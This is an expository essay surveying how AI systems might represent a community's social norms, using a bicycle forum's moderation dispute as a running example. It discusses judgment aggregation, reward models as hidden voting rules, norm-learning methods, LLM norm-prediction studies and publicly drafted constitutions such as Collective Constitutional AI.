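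Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, objects that List and Pettit rely on members to vote sincerely. Suppose the moderators vote on premises, and Hamid knows how the other two will vote. He thinks the remark should stay, so he votes that it isn't about the person. That premise now fails by two votes to one, and the remark stays. This is the outcome most moderators already wanted, so the procedure that was supposed to give the forum a mind of its own has made no difference. The vote has also put a falsehood on record, because the forum now officially holds that the remark wasn't about the person, while two of its three moderators believe it was. Moen (2024), in *Collective agency and positive political theory*, notes that political theorists who study strategic behaviour typically take aggregation problems as evidence against collective agents.

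The outcome of this dispute matters little for finding the forum's norm, because to predict the forum's verdict, someone who knew every moderator's sincere opinion would still need to know which questions the moderators vote on and whether they vote honestly.

### Preference training as a hidden vote

Similar problems arise when people rank options instead of accepting or rejecting claims. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, a second paper by List and Pettit (2004), compares their theorem with Kenneth Arrow's older one about rankings. Arrow showed that for three or more options, no rule always produces a coherent group ranking while meeting a few modest conditions. One of them is that the group's ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two.

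This problem arises in preference training because it combines many people's choices, often by training a reward model that gives each answer a single score. The reward model normally has no information about who made which choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They proved that a reward model trained on pooled choices ranks answers by their Borda count, the average rate at which an answer beats the others. This is equivalent to a well-known voting rule in which, with three options, each voter gives two points to her first choice, one to her second and none to her last.

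Training raises an answer's score when the answer wins more often than the score predicts, and lowers it when the answer wins less often. At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate therefore equals its actual average win rate. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, ranking answers by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

Suppose a model has to advise the forum on the spanner remark and has three possible answers: (A) delete it, (B) leave it up but warn the writer, or (C) do nothing. Of the people who compare these answers, 60% rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

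- A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, so its average is 0.6.
- B beats A 40% of the time and C 100% of the time, so its average is 0.7.
- C beats A 40% of the time and never beats B, so its average is 0.2.

The model ends up favouring B, although most people prefer A to B. If we set A's score at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 0.3 for B and −1.2 for C. These scores get each average right but every individual comparison wrong:

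| Comparison | Actual share who prefer the first | Share the reward model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| B against A | 40% | 58% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |

Without C among the candidates, A would beat B by 60 to 40, and the reward model would score A about 0.4 higher than B. Whoever writes the candidate answers can therefore change which one wins without changing anyone's opinion, which Arrow's condition is meant to rule out.

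Nobody ranks B last, while 40% rank A last, so a forum that wanted a compromise might well choose B. But a forum that chose the Borda count would know it was using a voting rule and could argue about it, whereas a developer who fits a reward model may not realise that the formula contains one.

The rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If everyone who ranks A first used Hamid's trick and pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would drop to 0.4 and A would win with 0.6.

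Comparisons also don't measure how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If 80 users in 100 each lose one point of benefit from reading about the grant and the other 20 each gain 50 points, the average user gains 9.2 points. But 80% of comparisons favor leaving the information out, so the chatbot learns to omit it. They also proved that no method can always rank options by average benefit from comparisons alone.

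The Borda result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. In a small simulation, though, the learned scores followed the Borda count closely.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible scores, so that developers can see where people disagree. They tested it on an Anthropic dataset in which half the comparisons recorded which answer was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful. The models weren't given labels separating the two kinds. On prompts designed to trick an AI system into harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. One version of the new model did so 13% of the time when it scored each answer by the bottom of its range, and it was almost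 as good at recognising helpful answers (66%, against 68%). When it used the average of the range instead, it did worse than the standard model, so the improvement came from using the bottom of the range.

A cautious rule like this gives something close to a veto to the standard on which an answer scores lowest, or to the group of people who like it least. Training rules that protect the worst-off group have a similar aim. Such a rule may combine judgments better than the Borda count, but choosing it still means deciding whose judgments should prevail.

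### What no counting rule supplies

Even a voting rule that everyone accepted would leave out three things that an AI system needs in order to represent the forum's norm.

Adding up members' judgments leaves out their reasons. List describes a vote in the French Constituent Assembly of 1789 on whether to have two legislative chambers. In simplified form, the reactionaries wanted to destabilise the regime and opposed a second chamber because they thought it would bring stability. The radicals wanted stability and opposed a second chamber because they thought it would destabilise the regime. Together they defeated the proposal, though they shared neither a goal nor a belief about its effects.

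Hamid and Joan agree about the spanner remark in much the same way. If the next remark has the same tone but is clearly about the person, Hamid will let it pass as teasing, while Joan will join Ruth in calling it an attack. A system that had learned only their verdict on the spanner remark would probably be wrong about the next one.

Adding up members' judgments also leaves out their second-order expectations. Most members who found the spanner remark harmless still expected the forum to take it badly, and no method of combining their own opinions will reveal that expectation. Polling members about what they think others expect would come much closer to a norm in Bicchieri's sense, but under pluralistic ignorance the results would contradict a poll of members' own opinions. The choice of poll depends on whether the forum wants to know what its norm is or what its members would like it to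 be, and the forum can't decide that by counting judgments.

Finally, somebody has to decide whose judgments to count. Anonymity requires equal treatment for everyone on the list of members, but it doesn't determine who is on the list. In the Pell Grant example, the company asked its customers, without ever deciding that high-income students should matter more. On the forum, 600 of the thousand members might want the remark deleted, while 35 of the fifty who write most of the posts would prefer a warning. A model trained on the forum's posts would learn mostly from those fifty. Somebody also has to decide whether to count newcomers, people who read but never post, and people the moderators have banned, who might have the strongest views on what counts as a personal attack. The forum could let people vote on who belongs, and Mongin discusses how the theory applies to this *group identification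 problem*, but somebody would first have to decide who could vote.

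## What must an AI system represent in order to represent a norm?

Suppose the forum has settled whose judgments count, and those members have made 10,000 choices between pairs of rulings. A system trained on these choices would represent which rulings members like. It could still fail to represent what members expect of one another, or who may change the rule, so it might moderate well for months and then make mistakes as soon as something changed.

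A system seems to need at least seven kinds of information to represent the norm itself. Some of these come from Bicchieri's definition, in which a norm depends on what people expect others to do and to demand.

| What the system has to represent | What could go wrong on the forum without it |
|---|---|
| The rule and its scope | It deletes the spanner remark from the joke thread, where members enjoy such remarks. |
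| Who is party to the rule | Visitors from another site flood the forum for a weekend, and it adopts their line. |
| What members do | It enforces a ban on swearing that everyone stopped observing years ago. |
| What members expect of one another | It assumes the forum will tolerate the remark, because 600 members privately find it harmless. |
| How members respond to breaches | It bans a newcomer for something that normally earns a sharp reply. |
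| Who may change the rule, and how | It obeys an ordinary member who announces a new rule, or ignores the moderators when they adopt one. |
| Where members dispute the rule | It rules confidently on a case that divides the forum, and newcomers think the question is settled. |

Some of this information may already be in a model's training data, but a single score doesn't separate the different kinds. Suppose a system estimates a 70% chance that a member will choose "delete" for the spanner remark. It may be that 70% of members find the remark offensive, or that nearly everyone finds it harmless but 70% think the others expect a deletion. If the forum published a poll of members' private opinions, little would probably change in the first case, but the norm could end within a week in the second.

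### Preferences as evidence of a standard

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers often misdescribe preference training as a way to give people what they prefer. Raters usually answer a narrower question, such as which of two replies is more helpful or less harmful. A rater can enjoy a cruel joke and still mark it as the more harmful reply, so her choice is evidence about a standard of harmlessness and may not match her own taste.

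*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point by comparing raters to jurors. A company can ask raters to apply a detailed rubric, much as a court asks jurors to apply the law whether or not they like it, so the results should not be read as a vote.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that developers should align each system with the standards appropriate to its social role, and use preferences only as data about those standards. Suppose most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories. Their answers are poor evidence of what the model ought to do, because a fair procedure for setting its standards might give copyright holders a veto.

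A majority can also be wrong about the standard itself. If most raters don't notice a form of discrimination, a system that learns from their answers will probably miss it too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest choosing raters who are directly affected by the harm, partly because they tend to know more about it. On the forum, this could mean asking the women who keep having things explained to them that they obviously know.

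Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by each kind of AI system to negotiate the standards for it. They argue that this is more realistic than building one system to maximise everybody's combined preferences, which would need an unusually benevolent owner. People with conflicting interests can often agree on limits that benefit them all, as drivers do with the rules of the road. But negotiators rarely have equal power, so an agreement may suit some of them much better than others.

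### Reading a community's judgments

Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, thinks developers are wrong to treat values as something to collect and install. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) applies this criticism to both preference training and constitutions for models. In her view, a group's norms result from a continuing process in which members judge, criticise and punish one another, so a list of norms records only the state of that process at one time.

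She therefore wants AI systems to have *normative competence*, the general ability to enter a community and work out what its members treat as acceptable. People can do this without knowing the local rules in advance. According to Hadfield, a newcomer should pay attention to two things:

- *What members punish.* Many models of norms concentrate on what people do. She thinks that punishment is more informative, because it sustains the norm.
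- *Whose rulings members follow when they punish.* This might be a group of elders or a supreme court. The source has authority because everyone knows that the others will look to it too.

The second point resembles Lewis's account of convention, except that here the convention is about who decides. A competent newcomer to the forum would notice that members stop arguing about a post once a certain moderator has commented on it.

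Hadfield also explains what a system could gain from this ability. Suppose a company pays a worker for every box she carries across a room, and someone puts a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks round the vase anyway. She can imagine that her employer would make her pay for the damage, or that people would think she was a fool. A robot that had learned only from the payment for boxes might knock the vase over. Hadfield thinks the worker fills the gaps in her contract by predicting how other people and institutions would judge her.

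Written constitutions have gaps too. A phrase such as "due process" is deliberately general, so deciding what it requires takes courts, rules of evidence and a way to settle disagreements among judges. The meaning of the forum's three-word rule likewise depends on how members and moderators argue about it.

AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview with Hadfield, describes fieldwork that supports her emphasis on process. She and her colleagues asked Turkana people in Kenya whether they would help enforce a ruling by the elders, for example that a thief must hand over three goats. People were less willing if the elders had broken their own rules by not announcing the meeting in all the villages, though the researchers were still analysing the data at the time of the interview. An AI system that recorded only the ruling would miss how the elders reached it, which affected people's willingness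 to enforce it.

The other finding is that people were generally less likely to say that an outfit broke an office rule against short sleeves than to say that it had short sleeves. The researchers asked different people each question. Similarly, if a company asked raters whether a remark was about the person and then applied the forum's rule itself, it might delete remarks that the same raters wouldn't call personal attacks.

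It isn't yet clear how to build this competence. Hadfield described experiments in which a language model joins a group of other AI agents. Some of these newcomers get a "normative module", which at that stage was mainly a prompt to notice what the others punish. The aim is to see whether the module helps them recognise the group's rules, including "silly rules" that serve no practical purpose. Silly rules make a good test because a newcomer can't work them out from what would be useful. She presented the work as in progress and gave no results.

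Relying on punishment to identify norms is also difficult because members rarely breach a strong norm. If nobody has insulted anyone on the forum for a year, a newcomer will have seen no punishment for insults. Under pluralistic ignorance, members may also punish what they privately accept. A system could then identify the community's norms perfectly and help to enforce a rule that hardly anyone wants. Hadfield accepts that communities can have terrible values, but considers it undemocratic for researchers to choose better ones on their behalf. That may be right, but it means normative competence doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

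### Inferring a rule from behaviour

A system can also learn a norm from people who obey it. If someone repeatedly passes up an advantage, a norm may explain why. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) built simulated agents that reason this way.

The agents collect apples in a small world. Apples grow more slowly when the river is dirty, so an agent has to clean it. Some land belongs to particular agents, and agents have roles such as cleaner and farmer. A norm is a rule that takes an agent's history of actions and returns 0 if the agent has complied and 1 if it has violated the norm. Some norms are prohibitions, such as not emptying the orchard, and others are obligations with a deadline, such as paying the cleaner within 30 steps.

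A learner starts with a list of possible norms and a low probability for each. It assumes that the others pursue their own interests but all follow the same norms. It also assumes that they usually choose actions that have higher value to them, with the probability of an action proportional to e^(value). After observing each action, it updates the probabilities of the norms by Bayes's rule.

One of the norms in the experiment forbids agents to take apples from another's land. Suppose a learner gives this norm a 5% chance of being in force and then sees an agent walk past an apple on someone else's land. In invented numbers, taking the apple is worth 1 to the agent and walking past is worth 0. If the norm is in force, violating it costs 4, so taking the apple is worth −3. The chance that the agent walks past is then

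- without the norm: e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) = 0.27
- with the norm: e⁰ / (e⁰ + e⁻³) = 0.95

and the new probability of the norm is

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.27) = 0.16.

One observation has roughly tripled the learner's confidence that the norm exists. If four more agents do the same, that confidence rises to 40%, 70%, 89% and then 97%. If a sixth agent then takes the apple, it falls to 66%. The learner still considers the norm likely after one violation because people sometimes break rules.

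In the main experiment, the learner considered 68 possible norms and watched three experienced agents that followed five of them. It learned most of the five within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn by trial and error needed millions. But it also came to believe in many norms that didn't exist. At the end it had found 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it believed in were real. A learner that found four of the five would therefore also believe in about eight or nine false ones. Longer observation didn't fix this, since 47% of the norms it believed in had been real a quarter of the way through.

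Some of the false norms overlapped with real ones. If there is a duty to clean a river that is 30% dirty, there also seems to be a duty to clean one that is 40% dirty. The learner also concluded that agents were forbidden to move when the river was more than 55% dirty, because the cleaners never let it get that dirty and so nobody had the chance to move in those conditions. A system watching the bicycle forum might similarly conclude that members are forbidden to post at four in the morning.

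The learner also made the opposite error. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaners, but they had to run after them to do it and often failed. The learner ended up only 40% confident that the duty existed, whereas a person would ask whether the farmers had tried to pay.

The learner represents rules and behaviour quite well, but not what the agents expect of one another. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan deliberately have it assume that all the other agents already know the norms for certain, because inferring everyone's beliefs about the norms would be much harder. In a case like the Saudi one, such a learner might predict what husbands do but fail to predict that telling them one number could change it. The experiments also include no punishment. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan point out that punishment would give agents evidence that a norm exists and a reason to follow it, so their method and Hadfield's could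 complement each other.

### Precedent and approval

Leibo and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, put approval and disapproval into the definition of a norm. They build it in three steps:

1. A *convention* is a pattern that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent, and not because it works better than the alternatives. They take this from the philosopher Ruth Millikan.
2. A *sanction* is anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval.
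3. A behaviour is *normative* when a pattern of sanctioning encourages it, and that pattern is itself a convention among a large group of people who mostly don't know one another.

A norm therefore needn't be a convention, but the approval attached to it must be conventional. Woodworkers hold their tools in certain ways because those ways work, but other people also approve of holding them properly.

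In the theory, an individual also decides what to do by completing a pattern, somewhat as a language model does. Given her memories and the present situation, she produces what would plausibly come next for a person like her. A sanction can therefore teach people who weren't its target. A member who reads "that was out of line" below someone else's post learns something about the forum, even if the post's author never sees the reply.

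Leibo and colleagues define sensitivity to convention with a thought experiment. Take someone who answers the phone with "hello", and rewrite her memories so that everyone in them says "duck duck duck". If she follows a convention, she should now say "duck duck duck" too. In symbols, let *a* be the old action, *a′* the new one, *m* the original memory and *m′* the rewritten one. She is sensitive to the convention if

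P(a | m′) < P(a | m)  and  P(a′ | m′) > P(a | m′).

Someone who holds a chisel a certain way because it is safer wouldn't change their grip just because the precedents changed. Developers could test an AI system similarly by giving it an altered archive in which the forum always left remarks like the spanner one alone, and seeing whether its ruling changed.

The theory distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, which they can't put into agreed words. People largely agree about who is standing too close but couldn't write down the correct distance. Moderators rely on both kinds. If much of what the forum means by "personal attack" is implicit, no constitution for a model will contain all of it, so the model will have to learn some of it from examples.

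Examples can mislead too, because people usually mention only their first choice. Suppose half the forum would prefer to delete the spanner remark, with warning the writer as their second choice and doing nothing as their last. The other half has the opposite order. Members who speak up will call for deletion or for leaving the remark alone, and nobody will mention a warning, though it is everyone's second choice. Leibo and colleagues show that someone who learns from such statements can adopt one of the extreme positions, which may be one cause of polarisation.

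This theory comes closer than the others to covering scope and sanctions, but it deals less with dispute. To keep the mathematics manageable, Leibo and colleagues assume that everybody completes patterns in the same way and differs only in memories. They interpret this shared way of completing patterns as a common culture. The experiments on finches and penguins suggest that people in one country differ more than this assumption allows. Leibo and colleagues also conjecture that established norms tend to persist and that newcomers adopt them, but they support this with argument, not new experiments.

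Leibo and colleagues favour letting communities adapt their own models and correct them as they go, instead of having one company decide what is appropriate everywhere. The bicycle forum could then teach its system with the same approving and disapproving replies that its human newcomers learn from.

### Values with reasons attached

Hamid and Joan voted alike for different reasons, which neither a record of sanctions nor a preference score would show. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value", which would represent why people value something and how one value supports another. The name comes from a distinction in philosophy between thin concepts such as "bad", which only evaluate, and thick concepts such as "cruel" or "personal attack", which also describe what is bad about an act.

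Edelman and colleagues reject preferences as a representation because they don't distinguish between the motives behind a choice. Someone who puts her career before her relationships shows the same preference whether she acts from ambition or from pressure. They also think that plain text isn't enough, because a written principle leaves the model to work out what kind of thing a value is and how to apply it. One result, they say, is that AI moderators ban members of minorities for reclaiming slurs, because the moderators have the words of the rule without the reason for it.

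A thick model would have to do three things better:

- tell values and norms from other signals, such as passing fads and addictions;
- represent shared norms and social roles, as well as individual goals;
- carry the reasons for a value into new situations.

An obvious worry is that somebody has to decide what counts as a real value and what is only a fad. Edelman and colleagues compare their models to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences without telling them what to say. They also argue that users of preference methods make similar decisions without admitting it. A developer has infinitely many comparisons she could ask people to make, and she can't choose among them without some idea of what people value. This is a fair reply to defenders of preferences, but it doesn't show that communities would accept any particular grammar. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach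 as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

### When groups share meanings but rank them differently

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, offer a more precise model of one kind of disagreement. They separate what a value means from how much it matters. Their model of a society has three parts:

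1. A *grounding*, which ranks courses of action by how well each serves each value. The whole society shares it.
2. Several *value systems*, each of which gives every value a weight. The weights add up to 1.
3. An assignment of each person to one of these value systems.

Suppose everyone on the forum agrees on how far each ruling on the spanner remark serves candour and kindness. One group of members gives candour a weight of 0.7 and kindness 0.3, and another group reverses the weights. Each group scores a ruling by multiplying its candour and kindness ratings by these weights and adding the results.

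| Ruling | Candour | Kindness | Score for the first group | Score for the second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the remark up | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Delete it | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The groups reach opposite rulings but mean the same thing by "candour" and "kindness", which is close to what Dryzek and Niemeyer call meta-consensus. Because the meanings are shared, a system can state exactly what the dispute is about. Averaging the two groups' scores would hide the dispute. If the groups were equally large, the averages would be 0.55 and 0.50, and the forum would seem to mildly prefer leaving the remark up.

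To learn such a model, the system needs people to answer two kinds of question about each pair of behaviours: which better serves a given value, and which they prefer overall. Ordinary preference training uses only one kind. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues judge the result by three measures. *Coherence* is the share of comparisons on which individuals agree with the common grounding, averaged over people and values. *Representativeness* is the average share of comparisons on which a person's overall preference matches her group's. *Conciseness* is the smallest difference between any two groups, so a system scores poorly if it creates groups that barely differ.

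The weak point is the shared grounding. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that societies nearly agree on what their values mean, and give medicine as an example, but this is doubtful for the forum. Some members think it is kind to tell a newcomer bluntly that his brakes will fail, and others think it is unkind even if it is true. If the second view is more common, the system will treat the first group's different idea of kindness as an error. Low coherence would at least be a sign to the developers that this was happening.

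A weighted sum also allows enough candour to make up for any lack of kindness, so a member who thinks some insults are never acceptable can't easily express this in such a model. And the model represents only people's own judgments, not what they expect of one another.

### How well do language models predict norms?

These proposals might seem unnecessary if ordinary language models can already predict our norms. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 555 everyday scenarios, each pairing one of 37 behaviours, such as laughing, reading or flirting, with one of 15 situations, such as a bus, a church or a job interview. In the United States, 555 people each rated the appropriateness of the behaviour in 50 of the scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 9.

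The researchers then asked language models to estimate the average rating that Americans would give to each scenario. They asked each model every question five times and averaged the answers. They then calculated how far each person's and each model's answers were from the human average.

| Model | Average error, in points | Share of people with a larger error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
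| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

Newer models have since replaced these, but the result is still impressive because the models had learned a great deal about American manners, mostly from text. Results were more mixed in older tests, where, according to Strimling and colleagues, models did well on structured scenarios but had trouble with subtle differences of context.

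But the models predicted an average, while the people gave their own ratings. Suppose half of a group rates a behaviour 2 and the other half rates it 8. The average is 5, so every person is 3 points away from it, even if they all know how the group is split. A model that answers 5 has no error. The researchers also tried rounding the models' answers to whole numbers. This made little difference to the results, but it doesn't remove the models' advantage.

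Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the difference. They defend the comparison by arguing that when people rate how appropriate something is, they are mostly estimating a common standard rather than reporting personal taste. This is plausible for belching at a job interview, but less so where people disagree about what the standard should be. The researchers suggest a fairer test, in which people would also predict the average.

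Some of the models' mistakes were about the scope of a rule. People gave reading in church an average of 6.4, while GPT-4.5 predicted 2.7. Strimling and colleagues think that people had hymns and scripture in mind, whereas the model treated it as being absorbed in a book. All four models also underrated mumbling at the movies, perhaps because mumbling usually sounds rude, though it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. The models tended to err in the same direction, with correlations between their errors of 0.29 to 0.60, so a forum that asked all four for a second opinion would get much less than four independent opinions.

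Even a perfect prediction of the average would leave out most of what makes a norm. If the spanner remark scores 5 out of 9, the whole forum may be lukewarm about it, or members may be sharply divided. The score also doesn't show whether members think the others would object, what would happen to someone who posted the remark, or whether a moderator could make it acceptable by changing the rule. And an average for Americans may be a poor guide to the views of a thousand people who repair bicycles. A model might represent some of these things, but this experiment didn't test for them.

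### Is correct behaviour enough?

A developer could reply that none of this matters as long as the system makes the right rulings. Human members judge each other by what they post, without asking for proof that anyone represents the norm in seven parts, and it seems unfair to demand more of a machine.

In a related objection, an audience member asked Hadfield why preference training couldn't extract the model of the group's norms that an individual presumably carries in her head. Hadfield agreed that people have such a model, but said that they keep revising it by watching what others do and listening to what they approve of. Her example was mask wearing during the COVID pandemic, when the norm changed repeatedly. A system that learned the norm once and then stopped watching would soon have been wrong.

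The developer could retrain the system every week, but this would help only after members had begun to behave differently. A year of correct rulings also fits many different rules, as Kripke's sceptic would point out. Suppose two systems have deleted the same remarks all year. One has learned a pattern in past deletions, and the other represents the fact that members expect one another to object to teasing. The moderators now publish a poll in which most members say they don't mind teasing. The second system can predict that the norm will weaken. The first has no basis for changing until it receives new rulings, and if it makes those rulings itself, it may prolong the old norm.

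The developer is still right about one thing. What a system would do after such a poll is also behaviour, so nobody needs to find a norm written somewhere inside the machine. But rulings on ordinary cases are weak evidence, and a good test would change one fact about the forum while leaving the rest alone. For example, the testers could tell the system that:

- the moderators have replaced the rule;
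- an ordinary member claims to have replaced it;
- many members have privately changed their minds, but nobody else knows yet.

A system that represents the norm should apply the new rule in the first case. In the other two, it should predict that the old norm still holds, at least for now. A system that only follows the latest statement about the rule would get the second case wrong, and one that only tracks opinions would get the third wrong.

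## What happens when groups are asked to write norms for an AI system?

A developer can also ask people to write the rules. Several projects have tried this since 2023, often with about a thousand people who have never met. They aren't a group in the way the bicycle forum is, and few could have had settled expectations about what other people want from a chatbot. The projects therefore produced proposals rather than a record of an existing norm. These proposals would become social norms in Bicchieri's sense only if people came to expect one another to accept them.

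### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked members of the public to draft a constitution for a language model. The 1,002 adults recruited matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The survey company's records didn't allow matching on race. The researchers also screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

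Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own, but don't discuss them. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Each participant had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators kept 275 of these, removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

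To choose among the 275, the researchers looked for support across different camps. A program compared participants' voting records and divided them into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. It then gave each statement *s* a score for group-aware consensus:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s),

where each P is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees. Suppose 95% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 80% of all participants support it, but its score is only 0.48. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74.

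The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements, setting the cut-off at 0.723 to get 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in the constitution Anthropic used for its Claude models. Three people merged overlapping statements, and the team reworded each one as an instruction for choosing between answers. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

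*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a legal analysis from 2026, grants that the public can understand and debate a constitution more easily than a mass of raters' choices. But it also describes the collective version as a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants chose would govern. The scoring rule partly addresses this, since even if everyone in one group agrees with a statement, more than 72% of the other group must agree too for it to be included. However, the rule only protects minorities that are large and distinctive enough for the program to treat as a group. If 5% of each group reject a statement and everyone else accepts it, it scores 0.90 and goes into the constitution. A group can also block a principle it dislikes, but it can't secure one that matters only to its own members.

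Huang and colleagues concede that their sample of a thousand Americans is small and not globally representative. An ordinary opinion poll of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, but here most people voted on only a fraction of the 275 statements. Each statement received at most 139 votes on average, with about 50 from the smaller group. If 85% of 50 people agree with a statement, the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. Some statements near the cut-off were probably included or excluded by chance.

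The two constitutions shared roughly half of their ideas. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on being easy to understand, and asked for answers adapted to people with disabilities. More of its principles described behaviour to aim for than behaviour to avoid. Anthropic's constitution had drawn on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the public participants seem to have come up with nearly all of their principles themselves.

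On most tests, the models were hard to tell apart.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language, correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics, correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rating by human judges | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harmlessness, rating by human judges | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

The ratings work like chess ratings, so a gap of 22 points means judges would prefer Anthropic's model in about 53 of 100 comparisons. The difference was barely statistically significant. The public model did better on a test of social bias, which checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information to answer. It showed less bias in all nine areas tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.

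More surprisingly, although Americans wrote the constitution, the resulting model's answers to political opinion surveys resembled Americans' answers slightly less, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. What people think can be quite different from what they want an AI system to say. Here, participants had asked for impartiality, so a model that imitated the public's opinions would have broken their rules.

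None of these tests measured whether the model followed its constitution. When the researchers asked it whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. That fits the public's emphasis on objectivity, but it is only one example, and the researchers had designed the prompts to bring out differences. *C3AI* (2025) noted that no one had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle. Anthropic nevertheless credited the research, in its 2024 model card for Claude 3, for a new principle on respect for disability rights.

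### Agreement on vague principles

Most statements in the Polis vote were not divisive. Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed, and the median statement scored 0.25. A statement with 80% agreeing, 5% disagreeing and 15% passing would get that score. They see this as evidence of common ground on how AI should behave.

But people easily agree on a statement that each of them can interpret differently. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, complain that voting for broad support often brings vague comments to the top. Their example from the public constitution is "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." If the bicycle forum used the same procedure, "Be honest but respectful" might get a perfect score of 1, but the moderators would still have no ruling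 on the spanner remark.

Huang and colleagues accept that people may agree on a principle but disagree on how to apply it. They also left the model to settle conflicts between principles, because each statement entered the constitution independently of the others. Their suggested remedies include discussion between participants, templates that call for more precise statements, and judgments of particular cases.

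Vague principles can still be useful. *C3AI* describes earlier research by Kundu and colleagues, which found that a few general principles about the good of humanity were enough to make an assistant relatively harmless, though specific principles were better for steering its behaviour in detail. A forum that only wanted to stop threats and slurs could probably manage with "be respectful", but a forum whose members argue about teasing would need something more specific.

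### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to avoid vagueness by starting from particular situations. They recruited 500 people who represented the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. Each person chose one of three requests to a chatbot and considered what the chatbot should take into account in its reply. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he plays on the computer instead of doing his homework. In the third, someone asks what weapons the rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021.

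A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed each participant. If someone began with a slogan, it might ask what she paid attention to when she made such a choice, when she had last acted on the value, or who she admired for living by it. It summarised the answers on a *values card*, a short list of things a person attends to because doing so is part of living well for her. Suppose she is choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend. She checks whether it is open only because she needs to have dinner there. She may also look for a place that allows an intimate conversation, which reflects something she values.

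The cards make some hidden differences visible. One person's card for honesty might list doubts about the evidence for her own claims, while another's might list chances to speak from the heart when it feels risky. In a Polis vote, both would agree that an AI should be honest. Participants could edit their cards, and 97% ended up with one they were satisfied with.

The researchers then compared values. Under their definition, a person considers value A wiser than value B in a given context if she no longer needs B there once she has learned to choose by A. This might be because A captures what was important about B, or balances it with something else that matters. GPT-4 wrote stories about characters who moved from one value to another, and each participant read three and judged whether the character had become wiser. If a majority thought so, the researchers drew an arrow from the first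 value to the second. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

To find the winning values in a context, they used PageRank, the method Google originally developed for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if arrows lead to it from other values that score highly. In its standard form, with N values,

score(v) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ score(u)/L(u),

where the sum covers every value *u* with an arrow to *v*, L(u) is the number of arrows leaving *u*, and *d* is usually 0.85.

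Suppose members of the bicycle forum consider how to answer a beginner whose brakes squeal. Majorities judge that explaining the fault is wiser than just giving the answer and wiser than just being friendly. Another majority judges that helping him find the fault himself is wiser than explaining it. Scaled to add up to 1, the scores are 0.41 for helping him find the fault, 0.34 for explaining it, and 0.13 for each of the other two. Helping him find the fault scores higher than explaining it, even though it has one arrow leading to it rather than two, because that arrow comes from a value with a high score of its own.

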